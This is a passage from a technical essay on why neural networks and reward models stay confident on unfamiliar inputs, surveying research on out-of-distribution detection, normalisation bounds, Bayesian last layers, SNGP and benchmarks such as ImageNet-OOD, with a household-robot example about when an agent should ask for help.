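In a transformer, whether normalisation limits the output depends on where it is applied. Each block normalises its own input but adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which skip connections carry from the first layer to the last. A large component of the input can travel along this stream without being normalised. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that a final normalisation just before the output keeps a single-number output below a fixed limit for every input. The proof also covers RMS normalisation, a simpler variant. The theorem applies to a reward model that uses a linear layer to compute its score from the final normalised features.

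Even when the reward is bounded, preference probabilities can be very close to 0 or 1. Ignoring learned offsets, the length of the normalised vector is at most g√d, where d is the number of features and g is the largest learned scale factor. If d is 4,096, g is 1 and the final layer's weight vector has length 0.5, rewards can lie anywhere between −32 and 32. A gap of 5 between two responses' rewards gives the higher-scoring response a preference probability of 0.993.

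The bound can also make predictions worse. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a polynomial from examples in the prompt, with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in that range, 0.62 when coefficients ranged from −3 to 3, and 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10. Kernel ridge regression, a classical method that predicts from similarity to the examples, had an error of only 0.23 in the widest range. The transformer's outputs levelled off at fixed values whatever the right answer was. Training without the final normalisation removed this limit, but errors still grew sharply.

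*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide, fully connected networks that gradient descent has trained to convergence. A single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output (the average over random starting weights) within a finite bound. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because even with layer normalisation, no single bound holds for the outputs of all the networks that fit the data equally well.

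Ziomek and colleagues found that small networks without layer normalisation continued whatever trend held at the edge of the training data, while the predictions of those with it soon levelled off. Levelling off helped when they trained networks on small proteins and tested them on large ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in a structural measurement, compared with 31% for the one without. Ziomek and colleagues don't claim that bounded predictions are always correct, since the trend sometimes does continue.

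There is also direct evidence that normalisation affects confidence in language models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes how researchers removed the normalisation layers from all of OpenAI's GPT-2 models (2019), fine-tuning the models as they did so. The resulting models were significantly more overconfident than the originals. This is partly because removing the layers disables neurons that regulate confidence, but the increase seems too large for that to be the only cause.

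The picture of a ray is misleading for text. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into one of a fixed set of vectors, so nobody can multiply its input by ten. An input far from the training data is an unusual combination of ordinary tokens, and a theorem about scaling is little help in predicting what the model will do with it.

### Drift towards a constant

Many experiments point in the opposite direction to the theorem. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in training, and for a network that minimises squared error, it is the average label. The pattern held across eight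 datasets, three loss functions, convolutional networks and a small transformer.

Kang and colleagues propose that a trained network's weights respond strongly only to the narrow range of feature directions that training inputs use. The features of an unfamiliar input line up less well with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which roughly encode the average answer. The team saw similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

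This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by a large number, so its features eventually grow. Kang and colleagues mostly rotate, blur or add noise to images, or replace photographs with sketches. These changes affect the direction of the features more than the magnitude of the input, and their theory assumes inputs of limited magnitude. The confidences in the table are consistent with a partial drift, because they are lower on unrelated photographs than on familiar ones but still far above what equal class probabilities would give.

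The drift has exceptions too. Inputs designed to fool a network move its predictions away from the constant. Random specks on photographs of faces did the same to a network that predicts age. Its age estimates rose as the specks increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A reward model could go wrong in the same way if an unfamiliar state happened to activate a feature that it rewards.

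### Why an average score raises no alarm

If predictions drift to a constant, the agent's behaviour depends on how that constant compares with its other options. Kang and colleagues built an image-labelling task in which a correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer earns 0. With ten equally common classes, any fixed label is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. An agent trained to predict these rewards therefore declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never declined, because declining is never the correct label for a training image.

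This worked because a blind guess is usually wrong. Suppose instead that 90% of a household robot's actions in training were fine, with the same rewards of 1 and −4. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0 for asking, so a robot that falls back on the average will act in a state it doesn't recognise. A model that reverts to a constant will ask only if asking scores higher than the average action.

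Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a reward model trained on them can give unfamiliar responses any default reward. If two unfamiliar responses both get the default, the predicted preference is 0.5, which at least resembles uncertainty. But if the default is 2 and a familiar response scores 0, the model predicts with probability 0.88 that people prefer the unfamiliar one. An RBF reward model would have the same weakness because its output returns to 0 far from its data, and 0 is the higher score if the familiar options are all negative.

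A fine-tuned language model's default prediction may come from a small part of its data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned reward models based on the language model Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers to questions were correct. Half of the familiar training answers were correct. The unfamiliar ones, which required knowledge the base model lacked, were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's scores drifted towards "correct" and the second's towards "wrong", whether or not the answers were correct.

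They used this to build what they call a conservative reward model for short biographies and plot summaries. Its training texts came from the same base model, which makes more factual errors on unfamiliar subjects, so the unfamiliar examples mostly had low rewards. A standard reward model, trained on texts from GPT-3.5, greatly overestimated the rewards for unfamiliar responses, while the conservative one didn't. In plot summaries, the share of true facts was 54% for language models trained with the standard reward model and 80% for those trained with the conservative one. The low default makes the agent cautious, but the agent can't tell a low score for an unfamiliar response from a low score for a bad one, so it still has no signal to ask.

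### Training on noise

The theorem shows that the problem comes from the architecture, so changes to training can only push it farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues tried two such changes. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises high confidence on them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) first alters each noise image slightly to make the network more confident, then penalises high confidence on the altered image.

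CEDA and ACET both reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value for ten classes. On noise tuned to raise confidence, the CEDA network still averaged 0.99, while the ACET network averaged 0.11. Accuracy on the original task barely changed. ACET also lowered confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images much more closely.

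The theorem still applies far from the training data. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8 to 45 for the CIFAR-10 network and to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit classifier, which is out of reach in practice. For the CIFAR-100 network it stayed at 9.9. Outlier exposure, which uses real unrelated images instead of noise, also leaves this gap. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, its FPR@95 on far-away inputs was 100% for three of five datasets.

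A reward model can't express uncertainty by spreading probability evenly over classes, as a classifier can, so a designer who trains it on noise has to choose a score for the noise. A low score makes the agent avoid such inputs, as in the conservative reward model, and only a separate output could signal the agent to ask.

### An extra class

Rashid and colleagues provide such an output for classifiers. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class meaning "none of these", with the logit

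z = w·h(x)² + b

where h(x)² squares each feature separately and every weight in w is positive. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features, but this one grows with their square, so it eventually overtakes them. They prove that no original class can reach a confidence of 1 in the limit, and that in a ReLU network the extra class wins along almost every ray. They train it on 300,000 assorted images.

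PreLoad's FPR@95 on noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000 was 0% for all five datasets, compared with 99% to 100% for standard networks. Results for an extra class without the squared features varied widely between training runs. A fine-tuned version of the energy score accepted all the far-away inputs for four of the five datasets.

The squaring adds much less on realistic images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, PreLoad's average FPR@95 was 6.0%, compared with 5.7% for the plain extra class and 51% for the standard network. Success far from the training data is therefore a poor guide to success nearby. A method that fits bell curves to the features, much as Mahalanobis distance does, was also perfect far away but missed 38% of the realistic inputs.

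The squared logit also depends on features that can grow. RMS normalisation without learned scale factors makes the squared features add up to the same total for every input, so the extra logit would be constant if the weights in w were equal.

### Uncertainty in the last layer

A Bayesian treatment replaces a single set of weights with a probability distribution over the plausible ones. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig show that doing this for the final layer alone is enough to limit far-away confidence in a two-class network. If the weights have mean m and covariance matrix C, the classifier's confidence is approximately the sigmoid of the absolute value of

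z(x) = m·h(x) / √(1 + (π/8) h(x)ᵀ C h(x))

Without the denominator, z is the ordinary logit. When the features grow tenfold, the numerator and denominator both grow about tenfold, so z approaches a constant. The method needs no retraining because it estimates C from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights.

The constant can still be large. With one feature and a mean weight of 1, a variance of 4 gives a final confidence of 0.69, while a variance of 0.01 gives more than 0.9999. In tests with several classes, which the proof doesn't cover, the treatment lowered confidence on noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000 from 99% to 17% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but only from 100% to 99.9% for the digit classifier. Applying the treatment to every layer lowered the digit classifier's confidence to 56%. The gain was small nearer the data, where the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from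 house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

For a reward model, the same calculation gives a variance of h(x)ᵀ C h(x). If the features grow with distance, the standard deviation grows as fast as the reward, and a query trigger based on it will eventually fire. But final normalisation keeps the features at roughly the same length, so the variance depends only on their direction. An input far from the training data therefore gets a small variance, and triggers no query, if its features point in a familiar direction. *RewardUQ* compared common uncertainty methods for reward models and found that model size and initialisation had the most meaningful effect on accuracy and calibration, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices.

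### Distance-aware networks

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to make a deep network less confident far from its training data, as an RBF network is. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances, which is meant to keep the features of distant inputs far from the training features. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises away from its data, replaces the last layer.

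To keep this affordable, SNGP passes the features through fixed random cosine functions, which gives a new vector u(x). As *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) sets out, the variance of each logit is

u(x)ᵀ (UᵀU + I)⁻¹ u(x)

where U collects these vectors for the training data and I is the identity matrix. If the squared components of the training vectors along some direction add up to 99, a new vector of length 1 in that direction gets a variance of 1/100. In a direction that no training vector uses, it gets 1. Cosines never exceed 1, so neither the logits nor their variance can grow without limit.

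The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. According to the survey, SNGP matches an ensemble's calibration and OOD detection with little more computation than one network needs. But SNGP doesn't capture disagreement between very different solutions that fit the same data, which is the kind of disagreement that matters when the reward is ambiguous.

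The limit on stretching also has to be strict. In a network with skip connections, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches distances by a factor below 1, two different inputs can't end up with the same output. *probly* (2026), which implements many uncertainty methods, sets the limit to 6.0 for SNGP, which is too high to guarantee this.

Even in a network that preserves distances perfectly, changing the wallpaper to green would alter the representation more than replacing a vase with a similar urn, although only the urn matters to the reward.

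## Why inputs near the training data pass as familiar

An urn that resembles a vase is close to the training data, so the ReLU theorem has little bearing on it. The urn can still pass as familiar because a classifier is trained to tell its classes apart, and its features need not preserve differences that never help with this. If a new object differs from a familiar one only in such ways, both get nearly the same feature vector.

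Li and colleagues show this with a small image network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which reached 95% accuracy. Features like fur or ears would have been enough to identify the cats, because aeroplanes and trucks have neither, and nothing in training required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. When the team tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

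A better scoring function can't fix this, because any detector that works from the features h(x) computes g(h(x)) for some function g. If h(dog) = h(cat), every g gives the two animals the same score. The logits, the softmax probabilities and any reward computed from those features are also the same for both. This happens even when the photographs are easy to tell apart, because the network has discarded the difference between them.

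Classifiers tend to discard more information as training goes on. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe the extreme case, neural collapse, in which each class's features shrink towards a single point. The differences between one cat and another then disappear, probably along with much of what would distinguish a cat from a dog. They add that collapse often happens on the training images but not on test images, so it is only a tendency.

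### Missing features and useless ones

A network trained on a thousand classes has to keep many more distinctions than one trained on fewer classes. To find out how many are enough, Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, two convolutional and two vision transformers, on three kinds of unfamiliar image: close-ups of textures, wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, and images from ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes outside ImageNet's thousand.

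They then trained an "oracle" for each case, a linear classifier trained on the labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to separate the two. A real detector never gets those labels, so the team uses the oracle's AUROC on held-out images as a proxy for the best any detector could do with the features. They attribute the oracle's remaining error to familiar and unfamiliar images having indistinguishable features.

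A second test measures how much of a detector's error comes from irrelevant features. The team ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75 on all the features and 0.87 on the best directions, while the oracle reaches 0.90. The total error of 0.25 then splits into 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.03 from everything else.

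Even the oracle could not separate the images cleanly on the challenging datasets. Choosing the best directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two transformers it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

Irrelevant features make detection much worse because their noise adds up. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a new object is shifted by 4 along one of them. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.995. Mahalanobis distance adds up all 512 squared deviations, so familiar images score 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. The shift adds only 16 to the new object's expected score, so the AUROC falls to about 0.64.

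The designer can't pick out the useful directions in advance, because they depend on what the novelty is. In one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting textures and wildlife. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two refined scores designed to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data, brought the transformers little or no benefit.

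Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is too strong. The oracle draws only a flat boundary through the features of the last layer. A curved boundary might separate images that the oracle confuses, and an earlier layer might retain differences that the last layer has lost. The figures are good evidence that detection from final features is hard, but they don't set a strict limit.

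### Which label, or any label at all

A confident classifier can still be looking at something it has never seen, because its confidence answers a narrower question. The probability that an image x shows class k is

P(k | x) = P(k | x, the class is known) × P(the class is known | x)

A softmax output estimates only the first factor, the probability of each class given that one of the known classes is right, because its values add up to one over those classes. If an aeroplane shares features with cats, a cat-and-dog classifier might give "cat" a probability of 0.98. If the probability that the image shows either animal is only 0.01, the probability that it shows a cat is 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1%. The 0.01 is the second factor, and training on cats and dogs provides no examples from which to learn it.

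Confidence-based scores can make familiar images look novel and novel images look familiar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several labelled things, such as a desk with a keyboard on it, and a classifier can reasonably split its confidence between the labels. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence it had for real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about close-ups of stripes as about familiar images, and every confidence-based score did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart.

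Across 14 ImageNet models and the same three unfamiliar datasets, the average FPR@95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for energy and two other scores. An agent that used one of these scores as its trigger would have accepted most of the new images as familiar. The largest version of DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled internet images, had the best result on ImageNet-OOD. It still accepted 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images by maximum softmax probability and 45% by its largest logit.

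In the language tests, Li and colleagues took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on two other collections. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR@95 was 95% to 96%. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so it is a case of covariate shift. A model that handles captions correctly doesn't need to flag them, and the high rate shows only that confidence is a poor test of where a sentence came from. On QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, they report a rate above 92% in their text but 83% to 88% in their detailed results. This rate is somewhat lower than SNLI's but more worrying, because QNLI poses a different task, judging whether a passage answers a question.

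### Noticing what is missing

Detectors do catch some new classes, and Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose an explanation in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They study the maximum logit, a score closely related to the energy score, where a low value suggests novelty. They hypothesize that this score detects new classes mainly because familiar features are absent, and hardly at all because new features are present.

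A logit is a weighted sum of features, many of which respond to a pattern such as a wheel or a wing. An object from a new class usually activates fewer of them, so the sum is smaller. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about 10 features above a level of 1, while images of the other four classes activated about 6.

To check that these features belong to the object and not its background, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven others. They blurred the object in each familiar image and recorded which features changed. Features that fell with blurring, and that normally raise a class's logit, accounted for virtually all of the variation in novelty scores among the 857 images of held-out objects. For the image that scored as most novel, weaker responses from these features lowered the logit by 6.2. Features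 that signal something missing, and count against the class, lowered it by another 1.1. The two remaining types contributed less than 0.2 between them. (The blurring left each object's outline visible, so features that respond only to outlines may have gone uncounted.)

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something covers a familiar object, since that removes familiar features too. Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, as predicted. A third prediction was that Mahalanobis distance would do worse than the maximum logit, because the distance counts features irrelevant to the class. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.63 on five datasets, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for the maximum logit.

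A new class that shares few features with the training classes activates the network only weakly, so the detector flags it as novel. A new class that shares most of their features, as dogs do with cats, gets a high familiarity score. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this second outcome the "familiarity trap".

### A hearing aid among the crumbs

Dietterich and Guyer point out that this kind of detector must fail on an image that contains both a familiar object and a new one. This may be the most common case for an agent, because new things usually appear in familiar places.

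Suppose a robot clears the table after dinner by sweeping whatever is left into the bin. It recognises the situation from three features, which respond to plates, cutlery and crumbs, and adds their activations to get the logit for "table after dinner". If the logit is below, say, 7, it asks a person.

| Scene | Plates | Cutlery | Crumbs | Logit | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary table after dinner | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | no |
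| The same table, with a hearing aid among the crumbs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | no |
| The hearing aid on an empty table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| An ordinary table, with a newspaper over the plates | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | yes |

No training image contained a hearing aid, so no feature responds to one. The robot asks about a newspaper, and about the hearing aid when it lies alone and nothing would prompt the robot to start sweeping. It doesn't ask when it is about to sweep the hearing aid into the bin. Mahalanobis distance would also miss the hearing aid in this second scene, because the feature vector is the same as it would be without the hearing aid. A reward model that uses the same features would score sweeping as highly as usual. In a real network, the hearing aid would probably shift some features slightly, but a detector would catch it only if the shift stood out from the ordinary variation between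 dinners.

Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately. The detector would then score the hearing aid on its own, as in the third row, if the object finder can pick out objects outside its known categories. To find such objects, they propose training detectors of generic "interesting" content. A region that these detectors flag but that activates few learned features would count as new.

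### Combining scores and training on outliers

Li and colleagues tested common fixes, including combining a feature-based score with a confidence-based one in the hope that each would catch what the other misses. Adding Mahalanobis distance to maximum softmax probability helped some models detect textures but had no clear advantage on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores depend on the same features, so the combination also fails where the features of familiar and novel inputs overlap.

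Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The network sees a second collection of images, the outliers, and minimises

average loss on the training images + α × average loss on the outliers, with equal probability for every class as the correct answer

This trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers. Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier with α = 0.5. Detection improved on most datasets containing new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. However, accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by over 10% on images that showed the familiar classes in changed conditions, such as blur, fog or another camera. A robot trained this way might ask about the urn, but it would also be less confident about vases in poor light.

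Some of the apparent gain from training on outliers may come from recognising a particular dataset. A collection of images often has its own cropping, resolution or colour balance, and a detector can learn those. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) observes that the usual check, on held-out images from the same collection, can't reveal this, because a direction that identifies the collection works equally well on the training and held-out images. A fair test has to hold out the entire collection.

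A designer can also train the network with an extra class for anything outside the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other". It then correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Using only two kinds of outlier in training makes this a harsh test. Rashid and colleagues trained their extra class on a far more varied collection, and it missed few realistic new images. The outcome still depends on whether someone thought to include examples like the ones the agent will meet, which is the same problem as the designer who forgot lava.

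### More data and more certainty

Bayesian methods are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which seems closer to what an agent needs. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though new classes are just as new. They trained a network with a Bayesian last layer, described in the previous section, to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, it got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

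In the variance formula for distance-aware networks, the variance in a direction of feature space falls as training examples accumulate along it. If a dog and a cat have the same features, they get the same variance, so each additional cat photograph in the training data also lowers the variance for the dog.

This goes too far as a general argument against epistemic uncertainty. The variance never falls in a direction that no training example uses, as when the robot in Lavaland stayed unsure about lava. Detecting something new therefore depends on whether the features include a direction for it. Dietterich and Guyer similarly expect only modest gains from modelling uncertainty on top of familiar features, and think that ensembles would have to explore different features to do much better.

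### Modelling the data itself

A generative model, trained to estimate how probable each input is, has no classes to separate and so might keep more detail. A detector can then flag inputs with a low probability density p(x). But the chance that an input is new depends on a ratio:

P(new | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(new) / P(familiar)]

The density of the training data is only one of these terms. *FLatS* (2023), a paper on text classifiers, argues that most distance-based detectors estimate only this term and in effect treat p(x | new) as the same everywhere. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) likewise defends the ratio as the principled test. But using the ratio requires a second dataset that represents novelty.

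Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with a mean far below 0, ranks larger numbers as more unusual and reaches an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible here. The wrong model does better because the new inputs happen to be larger on average, which the familiar data could not have revealed.

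The same thing happened with real features. Mahalanobis distance in effect fits a bell curve to each class. As the team deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance with a trivial one, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. One likely reason is that Mahalanobis distance shrinks every direction in which the training data vary a lot. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) argues that new classes differ from old ones in those directions. If so, the rescaling hides the difference.

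Density also depends on irrelevant details. Suppose a collection holds as many cats as dogs, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, which doesn't help it detect an aeroplane. Density also changes with the units of measurement, whereas the ratio does not. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) cites earlier work showing that, for this reason, density scores are unreliable even with a perfect density model.

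Another approach is to test whether an input is typical in some property, rather than whether it is probable. In 100 dimensions, samples from a standard normal distribution almost always have a length near 10. The origin has the highest density of any point, but its length of 0 is highly atypical. Its average coordinate is also 0, which is typical. The designer has to choose which property to test, and that again requires some idea of what the novelty will be.

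Modern image generators have the same problems. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, which learns to remove noise from images, and used its error as the score. The score detected wildlife photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct textures accurately without having trained on any, presumably because what it had learned about edges and surfaces was enough.

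### What broad training adds

Broader training reduces the problem, as expected if narrow training causes it. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 classes of CIFAR-100 and another on those 10 plus 80 more, then tested both on 10 classes that neither had seen. The AUROC of the maximum logit was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second, even though the score ignored the 80 extra classes. Training on the extra classes had made the second network learn more specific features.

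Pretraining on enormous datasets helps much more. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) fits detectors to the features of existing models without changing the models or using class labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and the similar CIFAR-10 as the new data, a large DINOv3 model reached an AUROC of 0.943, close to the results of models fine-tuned for the task. The paper also compares Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector on 59 combinations of model and task, across images and text. The gap between the two detectors almost vanished as the models grew, so the features mattered more than the choice of score.

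Later training on a narrower task can undo part of this. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how far each image's DINOv2 features lay from the nearest training examples. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the average FPR@95 on four unfamiliar datasets was 29%. When they fine-tuned the model to classify ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four. Learning to separate a thousand classes may have made the model drop other distinctions. The result matters for reward models because they are usually pretrained broadly and then trained on a narrow task.

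Higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Average detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the level of the standard training method, and then declined slightly (a rank correlation of −0.08). Above that level, accuracy seems almost useless for predicting detection. Techniques such as blending pairs of training images raised accuracy but compressed the features, which increased the overlap between familiar and new images. The match between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

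All 56 networks in this study learned from the same images, so the results don't show what broader data would do. The comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, which ranks 22 detectors separately within each type of network, doesn't show this either. They found that the leading detectors differ between convolutional networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned transformers. They also tried to predict which detectors would work well on a new network from the geometry of its features alone. This worked between two similar convolutional designs, but for 47 ImageNet models and for fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well.

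Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but doubt that scale will fully solve the problem. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best of six practical detectors did much worse than the oracle. They also found that some gains come from pretraining on the supposedly new classes. Models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, were much better at detecting those classes, with almost no change in accuracy. The DINOv3 result probably benefits in the same way, since a web-sized collection must contain plenty of dogs and trucks. For an agent, this is a legitimate advantage. Urns appear in web photographs too, so a pretrained network may represent them well even if nobody compared outcomes involving one.

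A detector can miss a new class even when the network represents it well. Balachandran describes his results as complementary to those of Li and colleagues. In 19 settings with documents, text and images, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the new class recognised it from the network's responses with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only on familiar data closed the gap with that classifier. When the new class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier scored 0.88.

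He also found that a faulty benchmark can cause failures. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office documents, far below chance, because its training data had included the supposedly new class. After he removed that class and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. But such faults don't explain the wider pattern. His test for them flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, and he attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair.

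Pretraining helps least when new classes look like the old ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tests this with eight image collections, each covering a single domain, so new and old classes share a visual style. Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained network's features missed 1% of images from other domains but 81% of images of new classes from the same domain. The paper calls detecting new classes within a domain "largely unsolved". A robot that works in one home, with one camera and similar light every day, will meet most of its new objects within a single domain.

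## Detectors notice changed appearance more than new kinds of thing

A robot that works in one home will also see familiar objects in new conditions, such as when someone changes a light bulb or gets grease on the camera lens. Many detectors respond strongly to such changes. Some rate a familiar object in a new style as more unusual than a new kind of object in the usual style. Researchers were slow to notice this because their benchmarks usually changed style and objects together.

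### Benchmarks that a detector can pass on style alone

Testing a detector on new classes requires images of things absent from training, and the easiest source is another image collection. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, common choices are iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, the SUN collection of scenes, and close-ups of textures. Yang and colleagues point out that each comes from a very specific domain. Even OpenImage-O, whose images people picked by hand for variety, comes from a different source than ImageNet and may differ from it in style. A detector could do well on such tests by responding to style alone. *COOkeD* notes that the change of style in far-OOD test sets makes them easier to detect.

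On one classic benchmark, a detector did almost perfectly using little besides image style. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) used a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested detectors on new images of letters, clothes, textures, objects and scenes. They computed a score from only the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer filter's response across the image. These statistics describe an image's style and hardly anything about what it shows. The score's AUROC was 0.998 on the collections most like MNIST and 0.9996 on the others, higher than for energy, Mahalanobis distance or maximum softmax probability.

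The team then tested what they call full-spectrum detection, in which a detector should accept known classes in any style and flag only new classes. They added digits from a postal collection and photographs of house numbers to the images that counted as familiar. Energy now usually scored letters in MNIST's style as more familiar than digits. Its AUROC for detecting the letters fell from 0.997 to 0.255, and its FPR@95 rose from 2% to almost 100%.

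The mix of test images partly explains this collapse. Restyled digits, mostly house numbers, made up 78% of the familiar images. A small network trained only on MNIST may misread many house numbers, in which case a detector would be right to flag them.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) had already separated the two shifts in *Generalized ODIN*, using DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 classes in several styles. They trained a classifier on photographs of about half the classes and measured how well detectors could distinguish other images from those photographs. Their own detector splits each logit into two learned parts, one for the class and one meant to estimate whether the input is familiar. The table gives AUROC.

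| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Hsu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Known classes, sketches | 0.755 | 0.845 |
| New classes, sketches | 0.818 | 0.891 |
| Known classes, quick drawings | 0.788 | 0.969 |
| New classes, quick drawings | 0.805 | 0.974 |

New classes in the familiar style were the hardest to detect. The new detector did better than softmax confidence whenever the style had changed, but worse when only the classes were new. Its FPR@95 on photographs of new classes was 86%.

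### New classes in the familiar style

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test detectors on new classes while changing the style of the images as little as possible. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet, so images of known and new classes went through the same collection process. They removed any class that includes a known class or falls within one. They also removed all living things, because those categories overlap ("herbivore" contains pictures of cattle). Finally, they removed look-alikes such as violas, which people confuse with violins. After about 26 hours of selecting and checking by hand, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

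They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Each detector had to separate the new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs and from known classes with a changed appearance. The changed images were photographs with blur, noise or other corruptions, renditions such as paintings, toys and tattoos, and sketches. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors.

| Detector | New classes vs ordinary photographs | vs corrupted photographs | vs renditions | vs sketches |
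|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
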